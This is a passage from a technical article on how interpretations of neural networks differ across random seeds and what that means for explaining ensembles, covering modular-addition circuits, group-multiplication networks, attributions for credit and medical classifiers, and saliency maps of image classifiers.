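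Real ensembles are much smaller than that. The score for any one wrong answer varies between five-frequency runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and averaging K runs divides this by √K. Averaging ten runs still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.48, so some wrong answer scores higher than the others by chance. The frequencies that Nanda and colleagues list for their five runs provide an example.

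| Run | Frequencies | Distance of the runners-up | Their score | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | ±16 | 2.59 | 5 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | ±11 | 2.63 | 4 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | ±51 | 2.45 | 3 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | ±48 | 2.48 | 4 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | ±46 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Average of the five | 17 different ones | ±11 | 1.67 | 4 |

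The runner-up, the answer with the second-highest score, is different in each of the five runs. The average has the same runner-up as seed 1, so an analyst who studied only one of the other four runs would name the wrong runner-up for the average. The runner-up is also weaker in the average, where it gets 42% of the right answer's score, compared with between 52% and 82% in the single runs.

These figures assume equal weights, but the main run relies more on frequencies 42 and 52 than on the other three. With weights proportional to the coefficients that Nanda and colleagues report, its runners-up move from ±16 to ±22. The runners-up therefore depend on the weights even in a single run, so these figures illustrate the effect of averaging and do not predict how the actual networks behave.

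The claim that the network depends on frequency 14 also describes the main run fairly well but the ensemble poorly. In the main run under equal weights, deleting frequency 14 cuts the right answer's lead from 2.41 to 1.46. Deleting it from the average of the five runs cuts the lead only from 2.33 to 2.00, because the other four runs never used it.

If five analysts pool their lists of frequencies and weights, they still have a complete formula for the ensemble's scores. They have to average the scores before identifying the runner-up, as with rankings of input features.

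### Why every frequency should be equally likely

The figure of −0.045 assumes that all frequencies are equally common across seeds. When p is prime, we have good reason to expect this. If we rename every number x as u·x modulo p, for any u from 1 to p − 1, the task is still addition modulo p, because a + b = c implies u·a + u·b = u·c. But the renaming can change which frequency a network uses, and some choice of u turns any frequency into any other. For example, with p = 7 and u = 2, a network that uses frequency 2 on the old names uses frequency 1 on the new ones.

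Nothing in the network's input or random starting weights distinguishes the old names from the new, because each number is a separate symbol, with no information about order or size, and the weights are drawn the same way for every symbol. If the network trains on every pair, or on a new random selection for each run, each frequency therefore has the same chance of being learned. However, members of an ensemble usually share one training set. When that set holds only 30% of the pairs, the selection could favour some frequencies, and the members would then have more in common than the calculation assumes.

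McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the same renaming in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) to compare units with different frequencies, since a suitable renaming gives any unit frequency 1. They also assume uniformly random frequencies in a theorem about how many frequencies a network needs. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score.

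The symmetry argument fails when the modulus is not prime. McCracken and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 66 and found that every design they tried tended to learn frequencies that divide 66. No renaming turns frequency 11 into frequency 1, because 11 shares a factor with 66. For frequency 11, the score is cos(πd/3), which equals 1 whenever d is a multiple of 6, so answers that are off by 6, 12 or 18 tie with the right one and other frequencies have to separate them. If many runs rely on frequency 11, these wrong answers keep a relatively high score in the average, and an analyst who finds them in one run has some reason to expect them in the ensemble.

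### Shuffling five objects

Chughtai and colleagues extended the mechanism from modular addition to other kinds of composition. In their main task, the inputs a and b are two rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a system called S5.

The proposed mechanism replaces angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for ab·c⁻¹. The trace is largest when c equals ab. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is one representation.

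S5 has six basic representations that a network can use in this way. Chughtai and colleagues trained the same network design from 50 random seeds and recorded which representations each run learned. The one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation were the most common. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and no run learned the six-dimensional one. Most runs used two representations, but some used more.

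Simplicity did not explain which representations the networks learned. Runs often learned five-dimensional representations when a four-dimensional one would have been enough. They also learned the standard representation more often than a four-dimensional alternative that performs better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation across seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds for each combination. Because of this variation, they accept only weak universality and warn that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how networks behave on a task.

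That warning holds for mechanisms, but the average may resemble a single run more closely on this task than on modular addition. For the common pair of representations, the standard representation's trace contributes to c's score the number of positions in which c agrees with the right answer, minus 1. The sign representation adds 1 to the score if an even number of swaps turns the right answer into c, and subtracts 1 if the number is odd.

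| How c differs from the right answer | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Three objects change places in a cycle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two objects swap places | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Two separate pairs swap places | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining wrong answers score 0 or less, so the runners-up are the answers with three objects cycled. This is still true with the weights that Chughtai and colleagues measured in their main run. No renaming can turn the sign representation into the standard one, because their matrices have different sizes. In the 50 runs, networks learned some representations more often than others. As long as the sign and standard representations dominate, the average has the same runners-up as a typical run.

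The failure of strong universality therefore affects the average differently in the two tasks. In modular addition, the seed determines which of the interchangeable options a network learns, and these differences cancel in the average. The options in S5 have different properties, and the ones that networks learn more often influence the average.

### Do the runs use the same algorithm?

The runs described so far differ only in which frequencies or representations they use. Other researchers dispute whether networks trained on these tasks share an algorithm.

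Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the S5 set-up of Chughtai and colleagues and reached a different explanation. In their account, most of the network's units test a condition such as whether the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in position 5. Each of the two inputs adds a number to the unit's total, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers sum to zero when the combined rearrangement passes the test, and only then. A unit outputs 0 for negative totals as well as for a total of zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to tell these cases apart. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, identify any rearrangement of five objects. The rearrangements that pass a test form what mathematicians call a coset, so Stander and colleagues call the mechanism a coset circuit.

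The two accounts differ on the steps but can agree on the outputs. Suppose the last layer gives a candidate c one point for each position in which the tests show that it matches the right answer. The total is the number of matching positions, which is the standard representation's trace plus 1. The extra 1 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect how they compare. In this case, the dispute makes no difference to the average of the outputs, although it matters a great deal for describing the members' internals. Stander and colleagues conclude from the dispute that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even on a task this small and well understood.

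For modular addition, a similar dispute does affect the average. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use the name "clock" for the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues described, and report a second one that they call "pizza". It places the numbers on a circle as before. Instead of adding the two angles, it takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The direction of the midpoint determines a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is near the centre and its direction tells the network almost nothing. The resulting score has an extra factor:

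pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a transformer that added modulo 59. Its attention, which normally sets how much weight each input gets, was fixed to weight all inputs equally. When they kept one circle at a time and removed the rest, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks, each with attention set at a different point between fixed and ordinary. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza mechanism and networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came closer to ordinary attention. Members of an ensemble normally share a design, so most ensembles would fall on one side of this boundary, but an ensemble near it could contain networks of both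 kinds.

Averaging pizza runs over all frequencies leaves two wrong answers, c = 2a and c = 2b, with higher scores than the rest. The extra factor consists largely of a constant and a wave in a − b, and the wave raises those two scores. Modulo 59, the right answer averages about 0.63 and these two about 0.20, while every other answer stays within 0.07 of zero. For 3 + 10, the ensemble's runners-up are 6 and 20, whereas those of a pizza run that uses only frequency 1 are 12 and 14.

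An average of clock runs has no such runners-up. Predicting the ensemble's behavior therefore requires knowing which of the two mechanisms its members use, but not which frequencies each one learned.

Not every network fits either formula. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But Zhong and colleagues classified only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers as circular, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. They used a strict threshold and deliberately varied the design, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary run departs from a circle. They do show that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a circular structure. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line, and others along a more complicated curve. The calculations above don't cover averages that include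 such networks.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the only number in all the cosets.

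A prime modulus has no such factors, so exact cosets are unavailable. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a frequency's circle. Modulo 7, frequency 2 arranges the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A unit with this frequency might respond to 4, 1 and 5 together. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer lies near the centre of the selected group for every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

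The evidence covers transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Units in the first layer closely followed a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with the same frequency. In many networks, replacing the units' inputs with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theorem predicts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They examined trained models published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at the inputs to all the first-layer units that shared a frequency. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. They conclude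 that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This is strong evidence about the first layer, but it leaves a difference in the outputs unexplained. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's logit varies for reasons other than the gap between a and b. Their pizza example scored 0.17 and their clock example 0.85. Networks can therefore start from the same geometry and still produce different patterns of logits. Averaging many runs of each design would directly test whether both produce pizza-like logits. If they do, both averages should show raised logits at 2a and 2b.

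### Whether the shared description fits the average

Analysts of different runs are most likely to agree on the abstract algorithm, and much of it also describes the average. An ensemble of these networks still adds up waves that all peak at the right answer, and its units still respond to approximate cosets because they are its members' units.

The average of an ensemble uses every frequency that any member uses, so the number of frequencies in one network does not describe the average. According to McCracken and colleagues, a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus, and Nanda and colleagues found three to five in runs of their main design. Their five runs together use 17 of the 56 possible frequencies. Ten runs with five random frequencies each would use about 34, and 50 such runs would use nearly all of them.

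A large ensemble's scores instead resemble those of a single network that uses all the available frequencies, even though each member of the ensemble uses only a few. McCracken and colleagues recount earlier work on such networks, which have one hidden layer and receive each number directly, without first learning an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for each symbol). Theorists have proved that using all the frequencies gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers. When the frequencies have equal weights, the network's scores form the flat pattern calculated above, with one peak at the right answer and the same low value everywhere else.

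The shared description also doesn't specify which wrong answers score closest to the correct one. It applies to a run with frequency 1 and a run with frequency 2, which have different runners-up, and to an average that has no runner-up. To find out, analysts need either the frequencies and weights of every member or reliable knowledge of how seeds determine them.

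## Credit and medical classifiers

Researchers have a formula for what each network computes in modular addition, but nobody has one for a network that assesses loan applicants or predicts seizures. The usual explanation of such a network is an input attribution, often shortened to a list of the features that raised or lowered the score most. If the attribution method is linear, a lender that averages several networks can produce this list for the average score by averaging the networks' attributions. If the lender explains only one of the networks instead, the size of the error depends on how much the lists differ between networks.

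### Same labels, unrelated gradients

Two models can agree on every decision and still have unrelated attributions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove this for gradients in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For any yes-or-no classifier and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives the same answer as the first on every input. The second classifier's score has the same gradient as g everywhere except in a strip along the boundary between yes and no, and this strip can be arbitrarily thin.

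The proof builds the second classifier in three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into connected regions where the first classifier always gives the same answer.
2. In each "yes" region, shift g by a constant so that it is always positive. In each "no" region, shift it so that it is always negative.
3. Inside the strip, scale the result down so that it reaches zero at the boundary, which keeps the score continuous.

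Adding a constant to a function does not change its gradient. Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone for whom x1 is positive, and let g be sin(x2). Outside the strip, the new score is sin(x2) + 1.1 when x1 is positive and sin(x2) − 1.1 when x1 is negative. The decision still depends only on x1, but the gradient is (0, cos x2), so an analyst who relied on gradients would attribute the decision to x2 alone.

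A third classifier, built from −sin(x2), also makes the same decisions. If the lender averages the second and third classifiers, the sines cancel and the average score is 1.1 or −1.1. A small rise in x2 that increases one member's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so the average doesn't change.

The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist. Black and colleagues suggest that models that assign identical labels are likely to have similar loss, so training could plausibly produce either one. But the usual training loss depends on probabilities as well as labels, and two networks with the same probabilities on every possible input would also have the same gradients. Measuring how much trained networks differ requires experiments.

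### The same person in two runs

Black and colleagues used seven datasets. German Credit and Taiwanese Credit concern credit risk, and Adult concerns income. Three are medical: brain recordings with and without seizures, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and images of colorectal tissue. The seventh contains pictures of clothing. They trained networks from different random starting weights, 500 for each of the five tabular datasets and 200 for each of the two image datasets. From each tabular pool they drew 24 single networks and 24 ensembles of each size (5, 10, 15 and 20 members), then compared all 276 pairs at each size.

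For 57% of the people in the German Credit test set, at least two of the 24 single networks gave different predictions. On the other datasets, the figure was between 4 and 10%. A person counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so any two given networks disagree much less often. German Credit is also a small dataset, with 1,000 people. Removing one person from its training data, instead of changing the starting weights, led to disagreement about 26% of the test set.

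Black and colleagues compared explanations by taking two networks' gradients for the same person and counting how many of the top five features they shared. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between two different people in one network.

| | People on whom any runs disagree | Shared top five: same person, two runs | Shared top five: two people, one run | Correlation between two runs | Estimated correlation of one run with a large ensemble |
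|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 9% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Warfarin | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Seizure | 6% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

On German Credit, two runs shared little more than one of their top five features for the same person. Changing the seed altered the list almost as much as changing the applicant. This overlap figure somewhat overstates the problem for applicants because the 20 attributes are encoded as 61 features, with a separate feature for each category. Two runs therefore count as disagreeing if they rank different categories of the same attribute in the top five.

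The seizure networks had the lowest overlap, although they were about 97.5% accurate and their predictions rarely differed. A lender or hospital therefore can't assume that networks with accurate, consistent predictions also have consistent explanations.

The last column is a rough estimate of the correlation between one run and the ensemble. It is not from the paper, which compares only runs with runs and ensembles with ensembles. The estimate assumes that each run's attributions are a part shared by all runs plus independent noise from the seed. Under this assumption, if two runs correlate at r, one run correlates with the average of very many runs at √r. By this estimate, one run represents the ensemble well on Adult and poorly on German Credit.

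### Reasons that change with the seed

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, asked what this would mean for applicants. They used two credit datasets and one on car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained the best of 408 configurations 100 times, changing only the seed. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people who were not in the training data. They used the same comparison inputs for every model, so two identical models would have produced identical explanations.

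If the company switched from one run to another, the top three reasons would change for 36% to 72% of people, depending on the dataset and on how the method filled in missing features. This test is strict because it counts a person if even one of the three reasons is replaced or changes direction.

Contradictory reasons are more serious. Brunet and colleagues count a contradiction when a feature among the top five in either run raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. This happened in 0.6 to 20% of comparisons between seeds. Among the best 36 models from the whole search, which included different designs, the range was 20 to 63%. Not every contradiction would reach an applicant, because the feature may have almost no effect in one of the two models. But an applicant might learn that having several lines of credit counted heavily against them, when an equally good model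 would have counted it in their favour.

For linear regression, Brunet and colleagues work out when equally good models can contradict each other. Let a model count as good if its loss is within ε of the best possible, and suppose the feature is independent of all the others. In good models its weight can then lie anywhere in the range

w* ± √(ε / (v + α))

where w* is the best weight, v is the feature's variance and α is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The reasons can conflict only if this range includes zero. For example, if ε is 0.01, v is 1 and the penalty is negligible, the range is w* ± 0.1, so a feature with a best weight of 0.2 always pushes in the same direction. If the feature has a correlation of 0.95 with another feature of equal variance, the range widens to about w* ± 0.32, and the direction can flip. This is a milder form of the toy model with two equal inputs,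 and credit records contain many overlapping measures of debt and repayment.

Disagreement about the prediction did not reliably indicate disagreement about the reasons. In two of the three datasets, it was almost uncorrelated with disagreement about the top five reasons. In the third, the reasons tended to be less consistent for people whose predictions were more uncertain.

### Abstaining when the vote is close

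Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles, which return no answer when the members' votes are too evenly split. A selective ensemble works as follows:

1. Train n networks with independent seeds.
2. For each input, count the votes for the two most popular classes.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of those votes were a fair coin toss.
4. If the probability is at most a chosen level α, return the winning class. Otherwise, abstain.

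At the 5% level, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With two classes, ten members need a majority of at least nine to one, and 20 need at least 15 to five.

The test limits the probability that the ensemble returns a class other than the one most runs would choose to at most α. The class most runs would choose may still be wrong. If each ensemble abstains on a share β of inputs, two such ensembles give different outputs on at most a share 2(α + β) of inputs on average. This counts cases where one ensemble abstains and the other answers.

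In the experiments, no two selective ensembles contradicted each other. This is trivial for ensembles of five, which never answered, but it also held for ensembles of 10, 15 and 20. By contrast, for 15.5% of the German Credit test set, at least two of 24 ordinary ensembles of 20 disagreed. The selective ensembles of 20 avoided contradictions by abstaining on 16.5% of that test set and on 1.4 to 3.6% of the others. On German Credit, they abstained for 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones, although the gap is uncertain because the test set has only 200 people. A lender would have to decide the cases on which the ensembles abstained in some other way.

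Black and colleagues' attributions for an answer describe the members' average support for the winning class, not the vote. The gradient of the vote would be useless, because a small change in a feature usually changes no member's vote.

### How many members make explanations agree

Black and colleagues report that the agreement between two ensembles' attributions rises linearly with the number of members. It has to level off eventually, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. With the same assumptions as for the table, two ensembles of K members each should correlate at

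K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

which is known in test theory as the Spearman–Brown formula. For German Credit, it gives 0.80 with ten members and 0.89 with 20, up from 0.28 for single runs.

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested how many networks an ensemble needs to give consistent explanations. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights. They trained without dropout or the usual penalty on large weights, so their runs may differ more than a lender's would. Their main test required the explanations from two ensembles to have the same top five features with the same signs.

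On Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, the typical chance of passing rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, it rose from 0% to about 40% with 12 members. On German Credit, it rose only from 1% to 9% with four members and a smoothed version of the gradient.

To avoid training so many networks, Ley and colleagues tried two ways of getting more ensemble members from fewer trained ones. The first adds small random noise to the weights of one layer many times and averages the resulting networks. The second trains a low-loss curve between two networks in weight space and takes extra members from it. With both methods together, two trained networks matched the result of 12 on HELOC. Four networks reached 17% on German Credit.

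Explanations can agree without being correct. As Ley and colleagues increased the noise, explanations sometimes kept getting more similar while accuracy fell. In the extreme case, models that ignored their inputs would agree perfectly. The noise also changes the function, so the explanation describes the noisy ensemble. It applies to a lender's decisions only if the lender uses that ensemble to make them.

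In a medical study, *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained ensemble members to have similar explanations. They added a separate network, trained to identify which member an attribution came from. They trained the members to predict accurately while making that identification as hard as possible, and the system averages the members' outputs.

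In predicting high blood sugar from hospital records, a consistency score rose from 0.59 for single networks to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.3%. An ordinary ensemble's accuracy was 83.2%. Watson and colleagues call the general loss of performance slight and worth the gain, but a hospital could reasonably refuse to give up almost 11 percentage points of accuracy. The losses were smaller on most other tasks.

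The explanations were also consistent only for the average. When Watson and colleagues picked one trained member at random, it scored 0.26 on the same task, lower than an ordinary network. So even in an ensemble designed for consistent explanations, inspecting one member was a poor substitute for explaining the average.

### What reason an applicant is owed

If a lender decides by an average of scores, an accurate reason for a decision has to describe that average. A reason taken from one member may name a feature that had little effect on the decision, and it may lead to bad advice. Suppose a lender averages two scores and approves anyone whose average is at least 0. Member A's score is x1 − 2 and member B's is x2 − 2, where x1 is extra savings and x2 is debt repaid, both in thousands. For an applicant who starts at (0, 0), saving 2,000 more would be enough for approval under A alone, but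 it would raise the average only from −2 to −1, so the lender would still reject the applicant.

Averaging the two members' advice does not help either, because saving 1,000 and repaying 1,000 also gives a score of −1. The applicant needs savings and repayments that total 4,000, which the lender can find only by using the ensemble's score. Advice about what to change lacks the linearity that lets attributions be averaged.

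Even an accurate description of the average may not justify the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that equally accurate models from the same selection process are equally justified, as are their predictions, even when they conflict. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the chosen model, applicants have grounds to contest decisions at least as often as the models conflict. Higher accuracy could be a good reason to prefer an ensemble to a single run, but not to prefer one ensemble of 20 to another. On German Credit, such ensembles still disagreed about some applicants.

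Averaging over seeds also does not remove differences between kinds of models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), explanations of models with identical predictions credited different features in more than a third of cases, and explanations of tree-based models differed systematically from those of linear ones. For example, both kinds of model classified one defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear one. An ensemble of a thousand tree-based models would give a stable explanation, but it would be specific to tree-based models.

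Brunet and colleagues recommend telling people exactly what an explanation covers. A lender could say that the reasons describe the current ensemble and that its members disagreed about one reason. Giving every member's reasons would be more complete, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that offering people many varied explanations could eventually reveal the whole model, which companies want to protect.

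*But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) presents a method that returns a set of explanations instead of one. With high probability, the set includes the explanation for the true process that generated the data. That would help someone who wants to know what actually predicts default, but a rejected applicant who wants to know why this lender said no still needs an explanation of the lender's ensemble.

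### Keeping the disagreement on purpose

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, treat conflicting explanations as useful. They build "Rashomon ensembles", named after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well. Their method trains models on random subsets of the features and keeps those with similar performance. It then groups the models by their SHAP explanations and by how they respond to altered test data, selects models that contrast on both, and combines their predictions by voting.

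Members with different explanations should be less likely to fail together. If a hospital changes how it records one measurement, members that never used that measurement can still predict well. The largest gains Zuin and Veloso report are more than 0.20 in AUROC, on problems where a large share of the possible models perform well. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

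They also treat a split vote as a warning. If members that rely on different features agree, the new case probably resembles the training data, and when members disagree, the prediction is less trustworthy. A split is useful evidence, but agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because several features can be misleading in the same way. For example, if a hospital's sickest patients all go through one ward, and that ward affects many of the recorded measurements, members that use different features could all make the same mistake.

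The designers of a Rashomon ensemble select members whose explanations differ from one another, so one member's attributions would be an especially poor guide to the ensemble. Each member's explanation can still help an analyst understand a split vote by showing which features led the members to disagree.

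## Saliency maps of image classifiers

An input attribution for a photograph has a number for every pixel, and people usually display it as a heat map called a saliency map. The simplest version is the gradient of one class's logit, so a pixel gets a large value if a small change in its brightness would change the logit a lot. If a network labels a photograph "golf ball", the analyst hopes the map will highlight the ball.

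Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of such a map comes from the luck of the training run. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, from different random starting weights. The data were Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the networks' accuracies all fell between 87.4% and 89.1%. For every test image, they computed the 30 maps, then took the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's value across the runs. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

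SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the mean map, σ is the map of standard deviations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. At a ratio of 1, a single run's map typically differs from the mean map by as much as the mean map differs from a blank one.

The average signal-to-noise ratio for ResNet18 was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Across three network designs and two datasets, the average ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

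These signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) also give a rough estimate of the cosine similarity between maps, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity should be about SNR/√(1 + SNR²) between one run's map and the mean map of very many runs, and about SNR²/(1 + SNR²) between the maps of two single runs. At an SNR of 0.59, the similarities are about 0.5 and 0.25.

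On some images, a single run's map clearly disagrees with the mean map. For one photograph of a golf ball, the areas that the two maps highlighted hardly overlapped. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. The quality of a prediction was uncorrelated with the image's ratio, so it could not be used to predict the disagreement.

Woerl and colleagues computed saliency maps for the networks' logits. By linearity, the mean of these maps is the saliency map of an ensemble that averages logits, but it may not be the saliency map of an ensemble that averages probabilities.

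### Eight kinds of map

Woerl and colleagues repeated the measurement with more elaborate methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The others work as follows:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Woerl and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.
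- LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output.
- GradCAM uses an internal layer, made up of channels that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It weights each channel by its effect on the class, adds the channels up and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The last column of the table is a calculation from the ratios, explained below.

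| | SNR, ResNet18 on Imagenette | Range over three designs and two datasets | Runs for a mean map with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 | 60 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 | 26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 | 21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 | 19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 | 19 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 | 9 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 | 7 |
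| GradCAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 | 2 |

Only GradCAM exceeded 1. SHAP did worst, although it has a strong theoretical justification. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that closely tracks what a network uses may also make the differences between networks more visible. Some of the noise may also come from the methods themselves. LIME and common versions of SHAP sample patches at random, so their maps could vary a little even for a single network, but Woerl and colleagues' formula treats every method as deterministic.

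GradCAM's advantage depends on how one measures similarity. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two copies of ResNet50 with different seeds on separate halves of an ImageNet training set. The two networks' GradCAM maps scored 0.87 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. But the maps shared only about 100 of their 500 most salient pixels, compared with about 57 for plain gradients. GradCAM maps are smooth blobs that look alike even when their peaks are in different places.

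Coarser explanations can be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models by how much each region of the image contributes, rather than each pixel. The main correlations between models stayed stable when the researchers changed the seeds, although individual maps are known to vary.

GradCAM maps can be averaged across an ensemble's members, even though GradCAM relies on internal channels that do not correspond from one training run to another. If the ensemble is viewed as one wide network, each member's channels contribute that member's map divided by the number of members, so the ensemble's map is the mean of the members' maps. Many versions of GradCAM set negative values to zero, and an analyst has to do that after averaging.

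### What makes the maps noisier

To study the effect of network design, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 20 runs for each design. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of layer width. Extra layers lowered it, and adding non-linear steps such as ReLU caused the largest drop. The ratio was by far the best in linear networks whose training problem is convex, meaning that training has no separate local solutions to get stuck in.

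Differences in starting weights cause only part of the noise in the saliency maps. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a ResNet18 ensemble was 0.694 when runs differed in both their starting weights and the random choices made during training, and 0.830 when they differed only in the random choices. Sharing the starting weights thus reduced the variance of the noise relative to the signal, 1/SNR², from 2.08 to 1.45, or by 30%. This probably overstates the role of the starting weights, because runs with a common start may share features specific to that start, which remain in their mean map and count as signal.

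In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the dropout. They compared attributions between networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest agreement about the top features. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, agreement differed less between the three sources of randomness, so fixing the starting weights alone would not make image explanations reproducible.

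The training method also affects the signal-to-noise ratio. When Woerl and colleagues replaced their fast training schedule with a slower, more traditional one, the ratio for ResNet18 rose from 0.59 to 0.79, which means the noise was still larger than the signal.

### How many runs a mean map needs

Averaging n independent maps leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √n, so the ratio grows by a factor of √n. To get from 0.59 to 3, an analyst needs

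n = (3 / 0.59)² ≈ 26 runs

At a ratio of 3, the mean map has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the mean over all possible runs.

The true number of runs is slightly higher than 26, because Woerl and colleagues estimated the signal from 30 runs, and a mean of 30 maps still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Maps of pure noise would have scored about 0.18 instead of 0. Subtracting 1/30 from the squared ratio reduces the ratio from 0.59 to 0.56 and raises the number of runs to about 29. The correction matters more for the noisiest maps. For SHAP on the VGG19 design and CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 0.25, the estimate rises from 142 runs to about 300.

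The maps of an ensemble's five members are enough to explain that ensemble. Larger numbers of runs, such as 26, are needed for the average over all the runs that could have happened. At a ratio of 0.59, one member's map should have a cosine similarity of about 0.63 with the map of its own five-member ensemble. The maps of two separately trained ensembles of five should have a similarity of only about 0.6, so even a correct map of a small ensemble depends heavily on its seeds.

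### Explaining the classifier or the phenomenon

Woerl and colleagues are interested in saliency maps mainly as a tool for research. Suppose pathologists train a network to predict from tissue images whether a tumour will respond to a drug, because they want to know which features of the tissue are related to the response. The network's architecture, starting weights and training method influence the map but have nothing to do with tumours. Woerl and colleagues call such influences extrinsic, and those that belong to the phenomenon itself intrinsic.

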